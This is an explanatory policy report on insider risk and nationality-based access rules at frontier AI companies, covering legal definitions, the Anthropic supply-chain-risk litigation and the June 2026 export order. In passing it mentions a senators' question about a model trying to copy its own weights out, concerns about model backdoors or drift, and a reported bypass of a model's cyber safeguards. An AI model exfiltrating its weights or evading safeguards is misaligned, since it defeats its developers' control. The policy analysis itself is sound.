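# Nationality limits, security clearances and vetting for staff at frontier AI companies

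## What an insider at an AI company could take, and five kinds of rule for staff

Frontier AI companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, develop the most capable AI models. Many of their researchers and engineers are not US citizens, and some officials, executives and researchers in the United States want to limit, license or screen what those employees can access. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* notes that company-level figures are not public, so it is unclear how many people such a rule would affect. In April 2026, Republican senators Chuck Grassley and Jim Banks wrote to nine companies to ask how many Chinese nationals each one employs and how many of those have privileged access to its models' weights, according to Axios' *Senators interrogate AI firms on China safeguards*.

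The worry behind the letters is that an insider, someone with authorised access, might take or leak what they can reach, willingly or under pressure. So far, companies have mostly handled this risk themselves. Feldman, Xiao and Dagher argue in *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies* (2026) that the US government should treat it as a national security responsibility.

### What staff can reach

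Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who copies them can run the model. RAND, a non-profit research organisation, called them the "crown jewels" of an AI company in its 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights*, because a thief who has them gets the product of all the data, computing and research that went into training. Weights are files, so a company can keep them on guarded servers and off laptops, as RAND recommends at the second of its five security levels. The company can then limit who is able to copy them to a short list of people.

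An employee can also gain a lot from a model without copying it. Companies use new models internally before releasing them, and Just Security points out that the internal version is typically more capable and less constrained than the public one. Staff who test whether a model can help make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons may see answers that the company will later train the public version to withhold. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) covers this kind of access but excludes outside hackers unless they work with an insider, on the grounds that an internal model is probably no easier for outsiders to steal than a public one.

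An insider could also take knowledge of how to build the next model. Some of it is source code for training, but much of it is what *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) calls algorithmic insights, which are techniques, methods and design know-how that materially improve AI systems. These are found in code, documents, chat messages and people's heads. Some would take tens of thousands of lines of code to reproduce, while others can be explained in a conversation. Experts at a RAND workshop for the study said that an idea as important as the attention mechanism of the transformer, the design underneath today's language models, could leak through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party.

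Unlike stolen weights, a stolen insight doesn't give the thief a model to run immediately, but the thief can apply it to every later model. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method that trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. A rival who had obtained it before publication could have made each of its own models more usable. Between 2012 and 2023, better methods halved the computing needed to reach a fixed level of language-model performance about every eight months. However, a training recipe is useful only to someone with the chips, data and engineers to carry it out. A large competitor or a state is much more likely to have these than a lone thief, who could still sell the recipe to one of them.

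A hostile employee could also do harm without stealing anything, by corrupting training data or the tests that a company uses to judge whether a model is safe. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from a US intelligence research programme on tampering with AI, mentions a Chinese news report of an intern who allegedly sabotaged model training by altering code. But most of the dispute about foreign staff is about theft.

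### Why authorised access is hard to guard against

An outside hacker first has to get in by exploiting a software flaw, tricking someone out of a password or finding a way around the access controls, and each step can fail or set off an alarm. An employee already has access. Researchers open the training code as an ordinary part of their job, so the start of a theft may look the same as normal work.

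RAND's five-class scale of attackers gives a rough idea of how much an insider's access is worth. It runs from amateurs with $1,000 to the top operations of the most capable states, with budgets of up to $1 billion. The third class contains teams of about ten experienced security professionals who spend several months and up to $1 million on a single target. A lone insider has far less money and skill, but RAND puts them in the same class because a company needs about the same investment to defend against either.

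An insider who works for a state can draw on some of that state's resources. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list the ways an intelligence service might get such an insider: bribery, extortion, seduction, or steering its own candidate through the company's hiring process. The experts they consulted said these methods were the threat that deserved the most attention. This is the opinion of twenty people, ten of whom attended in person, not a count of actual thefts.

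Many leaks can also happen without disloyalty. The same experts worried about employees who give too much away at conferences or over drinks. Federal rules for contractors that hold classified information, published in the eCFR, the government's online code of regulations, cover this too, because their definition of an insider threat includes harm done "wittingly or unwittingly".

### Five facts about a person

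People who want to restrict access usually speak of foreign staff, Chinese nationals or employees with ties to China as if these were one group, but the terms cover at least five different facts about a person. Axios described the senators as concerned about employees with ties to China, while in the part of their letter it quoted, they asked for a count of Chinese nationals.

Citizenship is the legal bond between a person and a state. Immigration status is the permission under which a non-citizen lives in the United States, such as a work visa, a green card (permanent residence) or asylum. A person's country of birth never changes, and may be neither where they hold citizenship nor where they live. Ancestry is descent, and may link a person to a country that no one in the family has seen for three generations. Actual ties are current connections to a state, such as family there, regular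 travel, money, or dealings with its officials. US law already distinguishes several of these. The U.S. Department of Justice's *How to Avoid Immigration-Related Discrimination when Complying with U.S. Export Control Laws* (2024) warns employers about citizenship, immigration status and national origin as three separate grounds of discrimination.

Two hypothetical engineers show why the choice of rule matters for a company that wants to keep people with a Chinese connection away from its model weights. The first was born in Shanghai, moved to California for graduate school and became a US citizen. His parents still live in Shanghai, and he visits them every year. The second was born in Munich to Chinese students, is a Chinese citizen, and has lived in Ohio since she was two. She is now on a work visa and has no relatives, property or contacts in China.

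| The rule looks at | US citizen born in Shanghai | Chinese citizen raised in Ohio |
|---|---|---|
| Citizenship | Misses him | Catches her |
| Immigration status | Misses him | Catches her until she gets a green card |
| Country of birth | Catches him | Misses her |
| Ancestry | Catches him | Catches her |
| Actual ties | Flags him for a closer look | Misses her |

The first two rules apply only to her, and the rule about birth applies only to him. The ancestry rule applies to both, along with every American whose great-grandparents came from Guangdong. The last row is the only one that depends on how the two of them live, and the only one a company cannot fill in from a few documents. If he had broken with his family and she had a brother in a Chinese ministry, its result would reverse and the other four would stay the same.

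### "Foreign national" and "foreign person"

Two legal terms do most of the work in the rules, and they cover different people.

The federal rules for contractors with classified work define a foreign national as "any person who is not a citizen or national of the United States". The words "or national" exclude a small group of non-citizens from this definition. According to the U.S. Department of State's *Certificates of Non Citizen Nationality*, people born in American Samoa or Swains Island can be US nationals, who owe the country permanent allegiance, without being citizens. Everyone else who lacks US citizenship is a foreign national, including someone who has had a green card for thirty years.

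The export-control term "foreign person" is narrower. The export-control statute, in the U.S. Code's *War and National Defense* (2020) title, applies it to any individual who is not a US citizen, a lawful permanent resident or a "protected individual". The U.S. Code's *Aliens and Nationality* title defines protected individuals to include US nationals, refugees, people with asylum and most permanent residents. It excludes some permanent residents who fail to apply for citizenship, but they are still not foreign persons under the export statute, which lists permanent residents separately. The eCFR's *Foreign person* entry shows that the rules on arms exports, known as ITAR, define the term in almost the same way.

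Green-card holders, refugees and people with asylum are therefore foreign nationals but not foreign persons. The engineer from Ohio is both while she is on her work visa. When she receives a green card, she stops being a foreign person but remains a foreign national and a citizen of China. A dissident who fled Beijing and won asylum is in the same position. A company that bars foreign nationals from a project would exclude that dissident, even though the export rules don't require it to.

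Export rules differ on which country a foreign person counts as belonging to. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that runs most export controls, uses the person's latest citizenship or permanent residence. Its *Deemed Export FAQs* give the example of an Indian citizen who becomes a British citizen. Sharing technology with that person counts as sending it to the United Kingdom, even if they keep their Indian passport. Under ITAR, a release counts as going to every country where the person holds or has ever held citizenship, according to *Key Definitions*, Boston College's guide for its researchers. Sharing technology with an engineer who gave up Chinese citizenship for Canadian would therefore count as an export to Canada under BIS's rules, but to both Canada and China under ITAR.

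The label "US person" is less dependable still. The export-control statute has its own definition of a "United States person", and for most purposes this includes anyone who is physically in the country. Our engineer on her visa is thus a foreign person and a United States person under one and the same act. A Justice Department rule on access to Americans' sensitive data takes a similar line: the Code of Federal Regulations' *United States person or U.S. person* section counts a citizen of a "country of concern" as a US person while he or she is in the United States. (A country of concern is one that US rules single out as an adversary, usually China, Russia, Iran or North Korea, though the lists differ by law.)

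Everyday usage blurs these distinctions. ABC News' *Trump administration urged to ease restrictions on Anthropic AI models* (2026) described the June 2026 order that cut off Anthropic's foreign staff as applying to "foreign nationals". According to Just Security, it applied to foreign persons, so it would not have covered green-card holders.

### Five positions

Proposals for staff at frontier AI companies come down to five kinds of rule.

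1. Exclude nationals of rival states. Companies would keep citizens of China and other countries of concern out of sensitive work, or would not employ them at all.
2. License access by nationality. A company would need the Commerce Department's permission before a foreign person could use a controlled model or see controlled technology, and the answer would depend largely on that person's country.
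3. Require security clearances. Only people whom the government had investigated and approved to see classified information could work on the most sensitive systems, as at defence contractors.
4. Vet each person according to access and ties. The check would go deeper the more a job could reach, and it would look at travel, money and foreign contacts instead of stopping at the passport.
5. Protect the systems and do not sort by origin. Companies would limit what any one employee can copy, record what everyone does and require two people for dangerous actions, with the same rules for a citizen from Ohio as for a visa holder from Shanghai.

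These positions can overlap. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), a proposed standard for companies that expect attacks by the most capable states, has five tiers of vetting and requires two people to act together in its most protected areas. It presents the tiers as the closest a private company can come to government clearances, which puts it between the third position and the fourth. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues introduce cleared staff, "or an equivalent verification process", only at the highest of their five levels. At the levels below, they rely on compartments so that no single employee sees the whole. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) includes vetting in an agenda based on the views of more than twenty leaders in industry, government and research. Those leaders rated tamper-resistant hardware for storing weights among the ten most important items,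 but not vetting.

The five camps disagree on three questions. The first is how well nationality, or any other fact an employer can check, predicts who will steal. The second is what the law allows. The U.S. Department of Justice tells employers that they generally may not hire or fire by citizenship, immigration status or national origin, but it makes an exception for citizenship and immigration status where a law, regulation, government contract or executive order requires it. A company may therefore be forbidden to do on its own what the government could order it to do. The third question is how many researchers a restriction would drive away or keep from coming, and who would employ them instead.

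## The case for excluding nationals of rival states

The argument for excluding nationals of rival states is mostly about China. Proponents argue that Chinese law obliges citizens to help the state's intelligence services, and that the state can threaten relatives at home if a citizen abroad refuses. They add that vetting cannot detect pressure that nobody has applied yet, and conclude that the only safe rule is to deny Chinese nationals access.

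The argument is about what the Chinese state could make an honest person do, so someone could believe that every Chinese researcher at OpenAI is honest and still want the rule.

### What the National Intelligence Law requires

The first step rests on China's National Intelligence Law of 2017. Under Article 7, all organisations and citizens "shall support, assist, and cooperate with national intelligence efforts in accordance with law", in China Law Translate's English version. The article makes no exception for citizens who live abroad. According to IANS's *Chinese access to US labs draws Senate scrutiny* (2026), Republican senators Tom Cotton and Mike Lee asked the Energy Department in June 2026 how its security rules account for this law, which they said requires Chinese citizens to cooperate with the intelligence services when called upon.

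Scholars disagree about how far the duty goes. Murray Scot Tanner, writing in Lawfare shortly after the law passed, read it as placing new and active obligations on citizens and companies. Jeremy Daum of Yale Law School, who founded China Law Translate, reads it more narrowly, and the text gives him some support. The duty applies only "in accordance with law", and Article 8 requires intelligence work to respect individuals' lawful rights. The penalty clause covers people who obstruct intelligence officers but sets no specific penalty for those who simply decline to help.

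Daum's 2024 essay, *What China's National Intelligence Law Says, And Why It Doesn't Matter*, plays down the law's importance. A state that controls its own police and courts can put pressure on someone without Article 7. Donald Clarke of George Washington University made a similar point in 2019, in reply to lawyers who had argued that Chinese law could not force the telecoms company Huawei to plant backdoors in its equipment. He thought legal limits would not stop the government from getting the help it wanted.

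That leaves the worry in place but weakens the case for using citizenship as the test. Citizenship is the right thing to check if the concern is the statute, because the statute binds citizens. A company concerned about the state's practical power should instead ask whom the state can pressure. The engineer born in Shanghai lost his Chinese citizenship when he became an American, since China does not recognise dual nationality. Article 7 no longer covers him, but his parents still live in China, where the state could threaten them. The engineer raised in Ohio is a Chinese citizen but has nobody in China for the state to threaten.

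Supporters of exclusion could argue that citizenship itself gives a state leverage over an employee. A Chinese employee on a US work visa needs a Chinese consulate to renew her passport, and she would struggle to keep her visa without a valid one. This is a fair point, but that leverage is much weaker than a threat to someone's parents.

### Relatives as leverage

Senators Grassley and Banks argued the second step in their April letter to the nine AI companies. The Office of Senator Jim Banks published the full text in *Senator Banks Raises Concerns Over Chinese Espionage Targeting U.S. Artificial Intelligence Sector* (2026). Citing an April 2025 report, the senators wrote that the Chinese Communist Party runs pressure campaigns against Chinese citizens and ethnic Chinese people abroad who work on frontier AI. They described people with family or money in mainland China as "particularly susceptible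 to intimidation and pressure from the Chinese government".

This step is harder to rebut than the first because it does not depend on how a statute is interpreted, and it applies even to loyal employees. A researcher who would never take a bribe may still give in when police visit her father.

But the senators' evidence of risk concerned ethnic Chinese people and people with relatives or assets in China, including US citizens. The senators asked the companies to count a different group. A ban on Chinese nationals would miss those US citizens, and the senators did not propose a rule about ties to China that would cover them.

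The best argument for a nationality rule is that employers can easily check nationality. A passport takes a minute to read, but a company has no reliable way to learn which applicants have relatives working for a rival government. A nationality rule excludes only some of the people a rival state could pressure, but it may still be better than a more accurate rule that nobody can apply. How much better depends on how many of those people it excludes and how many others it excludes with them.

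### Pressure that has not come yet

The third step in the argument responds to the proposal to vet each employee instead. Vetting can find debts, foreign travel and undisclosed contacts, but it can't detect pressure that starts after the check. An honest engineer with parents in Shanghai passes because there is nothing to find, and an intelligence officer may approach the parents two years later.

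Khawam and Schnabel, writing in Just Security, argue that vetting based on risk would let US companies keep recruiting the world's best researchers while protecting national security. A company can continue vetting after it hires someone by repeating its checks, watching for unusual copying and asking staff to report approaches. It can also treat having close relatives in China as a weakness before anyone exploits it, and keep employees who have them away from the material that the fewest staff can see. Vetting would then only have to identify who would be easy to pressure, rather than detect the pressure itself.

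Supporters of exclusion have a reply to most of this. Repeated checks find pressure only after it has begun, and someone may be able to copy the weights before the company notices. An employee whose mother has been threatened also has a strong reason not to report it. Supporters cannot so easily answer the point about known weaknesses, because a company that limits access based on those weaknesses is applying their own second premise, and is choosing people more precisely than it could by nationality.

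### From a risk to a ban

If all three premises are true, they show that access by Chinese nationals carries a risk, but not that removing those employees would make a company safe or that no other measure would.

The senators gave a reason to accept serious drawbacks: stolen weights are closer to a finished product than to a blueprint, so one theft is enough. The chance of at least one theft grows with the number of people who have access. If each of *n* people independently has a chance *p* of stealing the weights in a year, that chance is 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> for the year.

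Suppose, using invented numbers, that 330 employees have access to the weights. Thirty are Chinese nationals, and each has a 1% chance per year of giving in to pressure and stealing the weights. Each of the other 300 has a 0.1% chance per year of stealing them because of greed, grievance or some other kind of pressure.

| Who has access | Chance of at least one theft in a year |
|---|---|
| All 330 employees | 45% |
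| The 300 others only | 26% |
| A tenth of each group (3 and 30) | 6% |
| A tenth of the others only (30) | 3% |

The strongest case for the rule is that exclusion cuts the risk from 45% to 26% while removing fewer than one employee in ten. But a company that gave access to a tenth as many people, whatever their nationality, would cut the risk to 6%. It could then reach 3% by also excluding the three Chinese nationals left in that group.

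The outcome depends heavily on the assumption that a Chinese national is ten times as likely to steal as anyone else. Exclusion would matter much more if the ratio were 100 to one, and hardly at all if it were two to one. At any ratio, excluding Chinese nationals is one way to reduce the risk, and it becomes less valuable as the company gives fewer people access.

### Senators, campaigners and technology executives

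Grassley and Banks asked the companies for counts of Chinese nationals and for the change in the number with access to weights. They also asked which roles, if any, each company considers too sensitive for a Chinese national to hold, but they did not ask the companies to exclude anyone. Banks's office gives May 26 as the deadline for written answers.

The question about closed roles is awkward for a company to answer, because the senators may call it careless if it has none, and it may be describing a breach of employment law if it has some. The letter also asks about many things unrelated to nationality, such as how a company vets staff with privileged access and whether it would tell the government if one of its own models tried to copy its weights out.

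The argument spread in October, after the FBI arrested an OpenAI engineer accused of planting a recording device at the company's headquarters. *An FBI arrest revives fears that U.S. tech companies are hiring spies* (Dwoskin, Duncan et al., 2026) described a fierce debate about Silicon Valley's international workforce, which some technology leaders called a national security risk. The engineer is a Saudi citizen with a green card, so a ban on nationals of China, Russia, Iran and North Korea would not have applied to him. A nationality rule that covered his case would have to include Saudi Arabia, and it is hard to see where the list of excluded countries would then stop.

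Katrina Mulligan, a senior member of OpenAI's national security team, had taken almost the opposite position in April. Dwoskin and colleagues reported that she called foreign hires a "national strategic asset" and wanted an "accelerated pathway to citizenship" for them. Becoming American would address the first step of the case for excluding a Chinese researcher, who would no longer be a Chinese citizen, but not the second, because the researcher's relatives would still be in China.

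Humans First, a conservative-led group that wants stronger guardrails on AI, published its "America First AI Policy" platform in the same week, and its proposals include visa restrictions (Gold 2026, *Conservative AI safety group proposes export controls, visa restrictions*). Such restrictions affect who may come to the United States or stay there on a visa. Unlike a ban inside a company, they do not affect a Chinese citizen who already has a green card and works on model weights.

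### The Pentagon's declaration about Anthropic's staff

The US government has used this argument in court. On March 17, 2026, Emil Michael, the under secretary of war for research and engineering, signed a declaration in which he cited Anthropic's Chinese employees as a security risk. He was defending a decision made two weeks earlier by Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, to designate Anthropic a "supply chain risk". The designation shut the company out of work on the national security systems of the Department of War, as the Department of Defense now calls itself.

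That decision arose from a contract dispute. The department wanted to use Claude, Anthropic's model, for all lawful purposes. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but would not permit its use for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (2026), the ruling by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California in Anthropic's lawsuit over the designation, recounts the sequence of events.

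The timing gives some reason to doubt that staff nationality drove the decision. Michael had set out the department's reasons in a four-page memorandum on March 2, which, by Judge Rita Lin's account, dealt with hidden backdoors, models that might "drift", and Anthropic's conduct in the negotiations and the press. Anthropic sued on March 9, and the declaration followed on March 17. The department had also vetted Anthropic for 18 months before granting it a Top Secret facility clearance, which allows it to support classified projects, so it had plenty of time to consider who works there. A defender of the declaration could reply that the clearance does not settle the matter, because a company can keep uncleared staff off a classified project while they still help to train the underlying model.

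Other AI companies hire foreign researchers too, so the government also had to explain why the worry in the declaration did not disqualify them. OpenAI announced a deal to supply the Pentagon at about the time the department broke with Anthropic. In the lawsuit, the government argued that the department could not trust Anthropic to protect its models because the company had been hostile in the press and had criticized the department's views on AI. By the time Lin ruled, this was the only factor specific to Anthropic on which the government still relied.

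That claim is much narrower than the case for exclusion. If a company with trustworthy leaders can employ Chinese nationals and still supply the military, then good management can handle the risk their nationality poses. The four-step argument contradicts this, because a threat to an engineer's parents is just as effective when the chief executive has good relations with the Pentagon.

### What the courts decided

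On August 27, 2026, Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. She found that the government had retaliated against the company for its speech, denied it a fair chance to respond, and misapplied section 3252, the statute behind the designation. The statute covers the risk that "an adversary" will sabotage or subvert a national security system. Lin read it as directed at covert acts and found no articulable reason to expect one from Anthropic.

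Judge Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California did not address the argument that Chinese employees make an AI company a security risk. Her ruling cited Michael's March 17 declaration on other points, above all his claim that Anthropic's leaders might alter or shut off Claude during a military operation. Michael dropped that claim in a second declaration a week later, and Lin treated the change as a sign of shifting justifications.

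Some of the evidence she accepted does bear on it. Nobody disputed that Anthropic cannot access, change or shut down a Claude model once the department has it on its own systems, or that the department and outside cloud providers test each new model before use. An employee acting for Beijing could do no more to a delivered model than the company could, so they would have to corrupt it before delivery in a way that the tests missed. A stolen copy of the weights could help China a great deal, but stealing it would not change the copy that the Pentagon uses, so theft fits poorly under a law about sabotage of the government's systems.

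Hegseth had also relied on a second law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, and only the federal appeals court in Washington can review decisions under it. In April that court declined to suspend the designation. Its order, quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026), gave Anthropic's refusal as the impetus for the designation. On September 25 the court upheld the designation by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas's majority opinion in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) opens by summarizing the reasons: Anthropic builds restrictions into Claude, these had stopped Claude from performing tasks for government users, and a dispute over a military operation abroad had left the department unsure whether Claude would work as needed. None of the reasons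 in the summary concerns the nationality of Anthropic's employees.

Even so, the second ruling may matter more for staff than the first. The 2018 act covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage or manipulate a product, whereas section 3252 refers to an adversary. The majority also held that the person needs no bad motive. *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), from CCIA, a trade association for computer and communications companies, explains that the judges considered Anthropic's conduct rather than its reasons. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress had meant the act for "nefarious actors" who use deception. CCIA shares her worry about how far the majority's reading could extend.

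On that reading, a future secretary could argue that an AI company is a supply-chain risk because a foreign state might coerce some of its engineers, and the company could not defend itself by proving its good faith. The secretary would still have to show that no less intrusive measure was reasonably available, and moving a few people off a project is an obvious alternative. If the secretary succeeded, the company would lose government business but could still employ whomever it liked.

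The ruling may not stand. Anthropic asked for a rehearing on October 13. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, published on November 20, Morse (2026) judged that the full court would probably grant one, citing three major cases since 2018 in which the court had reversed rulings that favoured the executive.

### The Energy Department's laboratories

The United States already excludes people from some research sites by nationality. The defence authorisation act for fiscal 2025 bars citizens of China, Russia, Iran and North Korea from the non-public areas of Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia, the three laboratories that design and support US nuclear weapons. The energy secretary can waive the bar for an individual, but must certify to Congress that admitting that person serves the national interest.

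Most of the Energy Department's other laboratories do civilian science, and many Chinese researchers work there. Cotton and Lee listed the department's figures for Chinese nationals in fiscal 2025 in their June letter, as IANS reported:

| What the department counted | Fiscal 2025 |
|---|---|
| Short-term visits | about 1,900 |
| Long-term research assignments | about 1,300 |
| Formal employment positions | about 2,100 |
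| Uses of laboratory facilities, in person or remotely | more than 5,000 |

These figures count approved visits, assignments, jobs and uses of equipment. They do not count security clearances or show that anyone saw classified work. Their total is not a count of people, because one physicist on a long assignment might also use an X-ray source six times in a year and be counted each time. The department had approved these people's access, although the senators described "thousands of Chinese nationals infiltrating the National Labs each year".

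In their letter, the senators asked whether Chinese nationals can access export-controlled technology, and what counter-intelligence assessments the department has made of laboratories where many of them work. The answers would help to measure the danger, since the figures alone show how much contact there is but not how much harm has come from it.

Cotton and Lee want to go further than present law. In March 2025 they introduced the Guarding American Technology from Exploitation Act, or GATE Act, which would restrict access to Energy Department laboratories for nationals of adversary countries. They and nine other senators pressed the department on the issue in January 2026. The bill covers government laboratories and would not apply to OpenAI or Anthropic.

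The laboratories are a useful but imperfect example for AI companies. The government can keep warhead design at a few guarded sites and let a Chinese chemist use a microscope somewhere else. Work at an AI company isn't divided so cleanly. The people who make a model faster, those who test it for dangerous abilities and those who turn it into a product may all use the same code and internal version of the model. A ban on sensitive work might affect a few dozen people at a company if it covered only those who can copy the weights, but it could affect most of the research staff if it covered everyone who sees training methods.

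A ban at private companies would also need someone to grant exceptions. At the weapons laboratories, a cabinet secretary who answers to Congress does this. Even there, lawmakers did not treat a total ban as the only safe rule, and they left room for citizens of the four countries whom the United States would want to admit. Identifying those people requires an official to assess each individual, which supporters of a flat ban say nobody can do safely.

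## Licensing access by nationality: deemed exports and the June 2026 order

The Commerce Department already assesses individuals in this way. A company that wants to share controlled technology with a foreign employee applies for a licence, and officials consider the technology, the country and the person before deciding. Khawam and Schnabel point out in Just Security that chip makers, aerospace firms and universities have worked under this system for decades. In June 2026 the department used the same law to restrict access to AI models, and Anthropic's foreign staff lost the use of the company's two newest models for at least two weeks.

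### How the deemed-export rule works

Under section 734.13(b) of the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which BIS administers, releasing technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States counts as an export to that person's country. Lawyers call this a deemed export. "Technology" means information needed to develop, produce or use an item. For example, an engineer in Texas who explains a controlled chip-making process to a French colleague on a work visa has exported it to France.

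The rule applies only when the foreign person learns something about the technology. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* quotes BIS's 2016 explanation that "merely seeing an item briefly" is not necessarily a release, and that "potential access" is not one either. So a company has not released files to an engineer who could open them but never did. According to Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs*, a company that sends technology under strong enough encryption has not exported it until the company gives a foreign person the password or other means of unlocking it. For software, the rule covers source code, which programmers write and read, but not object code, the version that a computer runs.

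The company then has to determine which country the release counts as an export to. BIS goes by the person's most recent citizenship or permanent residence, so anything released to the engineer raised in Ohio legally counts as an export to China, even though she has never lived there.

Whether the company needs a licence depends on both the item and the country. BIS lists each type of controlled item under an Export Control Classification Number (ECCN), and the entry determines which destinations require a licence. As a rule, if the company would need a licence to send a technical file to Beijing, it also needs one to show the file to a Chinese citizen in its own office.

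Each application covers one employee. It includes a résumé, which officials use to judge the risk of diversion, or the technology passing to someone who should not have it. The State, Defense and Energy departments also review export licence applications (S&P Global, 2026). Officials can approve the employee on condition that the company follows a technology control plan, its written procedure for who may access what. Until they decide, the company must keep the employee away from the controlled work.

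BIS licence exceptions let companies release certain technology to nationals of partner countries without applying for a licence, but Khawam and Schnabel note that no comparable exception covers nationals of China. Exceptions are for countries where the risk is low enough that nobody needs to check each release, whereas many of these controls exist to keep technology from China. The EAR place China in Country Group D:5, which the law firm Morrison Foerster describes in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) as the countries under a US arms embargo. China is also the largest source of elite AI researchers trained abroad, so AI companies would need licences most often for Chinese nationals.

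The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can license deemed exports differently from physical shipments. In a rule on quantum technology, BIS (2024) asked the public whether deemed exports should have their own licensing policy.

The State Department's arms export rules, ITAR, are much stricter for Chinese nationals. They cover weapons and the technical data behind them, and the department has a policy of denial for China, meaning officials refuse by default. ITAR also counts past citizenships, so a former Chinese citizen could be refused as well, although section 126.18 permits some transfers after a check of the employee's contacts.

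### Weights, answers and access

*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) distinguishes three things that export law could cover at an AI company: a model's weights, the dangerous content the model can produce, and any use of the running model. Which of these the law covers matters a great deal for staff.

Weights are the easiest of the three to fit into the existing rules, because they are the technology itself. When customers use a model over the internet, the weights stay on the company's servers. A control on weights would therefore hardly affect ordinary users. It would mainly affect employees who are neither citizens nor permanent residents.

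The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) created a control of this kind in January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration. Its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) covered the unpublished weights of certain advanced models under ECCN 4E091. In May 2025 the Trump administration told officials not to enforce the rule and said it would formally rescind it later, as Morrison Foerster recorded in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*. BIS did not remove 4E091 from the regulations until November 19, 2026, although many commentators have treated the rule as no longer in effect since May 2025. The category was therefore still in the regulations when the department acted against Anthropic in June 2026, but the department used other powers.

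A model's answers could count as controlled technology even if the model does not. Information can be controlled if someone requires it to develop, produce or use a controlled item, whether it comes from a colleague or a chatbot. Khawam and Schnabel argue that this has to be judged answer by answer. That is harder than classifying existing documents, which a company can do before anyone reads them, because the company cannot classify an answer until the model produces it.

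### A weapons test on an unreleased model

Suppose her company asks the engineer from Ohio, a Chinese citizen on a work visa, to test whether an unreleased model could help someone make a chemical weapon.

Opening the model probably releases nothing to her, because she only types questions into a window and the weights stay where they are. The answers to her first few questions are textbook chemistry, which the EAR generally don't cover because it is already published.

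She then asks about a step that amateurs usually get wrong, and the model gives detailed, correct instructions for building production equipment on Commerce's list. If those instructions are required to build it, and no one has published them, the answer is controlled technology and the company has exported it to China. The company needed a licence before she saw the answer, but nobody knew what the answer would be. If the model had described part of a munition instead, the answer could be technical data under ITAR, and the State Department's policy would be to refuse a licence for her.

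Khawam and Schnabel conclude that a company would probably have to keep employees in her position off tests designed to draw out weapons information, though it could still let them use the model for other work. The engineer born in Shanghai could run the test without a licence because he is a US citizen. She could do the same from the day she got her green card.

A company with a few such tests and many people who could run them can manage this burden. The burden becomes much larger if the government controls all use of the model, as the Commerce Department tried to do in June.

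### The June 12 letter

Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 use the same underlying model. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on June 9, 2026, with safeguards against uses such as hacking. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* explains that Anthropic released Mythos 5 to a smaller group with some of the safeguards lifted.

Three days after the launch, at 5:21 p.m. Eastern Time, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. It was an "is informed" letter, which imposes a licence requirement on one named company without a public rule. The department had often used such letters to stop exports of chips and chip-making equipment to particular buyers in China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*. This far broader letter required Anthropic to get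 an individual licence before sending either model to any country or releasing it to any foreign person, "wherever located". News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a reprint of Bloomberg's report, reports that Lutnick also threatened criminal and civil penalties. Anthropic had less than ninety minutes to comply, according to Gizmodo's *Feds' Legal Basis for Ban on Anthropic's Most Powerful Models*.

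Lutnick relied on two provisions, which the law firm Mayer Brown analysed in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. Section 744.22(b) of the EAR allows BIS to require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia.

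The letter did not explain what had created that risk. The two sides later gave different accounts, which Rozenshtein compares. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said that a trusted partner, reportedly Amazon, had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards that could make a working cyber weapon, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes a narrow trick, essentially asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. The company said that the flaws found this way were minor and already known, and that other public models could find them too.

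Both accounts are about what outsiders could get from Fable 5, and neither includes an allegation against an Anthropic employee. The order affected staff because it covered deemed exports, so releasing a model to a foreign engineer in San Francisco now required a licence. It is unclear whether officials had the staff in mind. Khawam and Schnabel cite a report in The Information that administration officials had earlier suggested barring foreign employees from frontier models, but had dropped the idea from an executive order on AI in early June after the industry objected.

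### Did it cover green-card holders?

Anthropic said the order covered "any foreign national", including its own employees. Cyber Security News' *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls* said it applied to the company's "non-citizen" staff. Both terms include green-card holders.

Lutnick's own wording was narrower. In the sentence that imposes the licence requirement, as Bloomberg quoted it, he put the term "foreign person" in quotation marks. Harvard Law Review interprets the order using the definition of that term in section 772.1 of the EAR, which excludes lawful permanent residents (green-card holders). Rozenshtein reaches the same result for a control on weights. The quoted sentence does not mention green-card holders, so they fall outside the order only because of the definition.

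This matters for a company that has ninety minutes to act. If its managers go by the everyday meaning of "foreign national", they will cut off permanent residents whom the government has not restricted.

### Eighteen days

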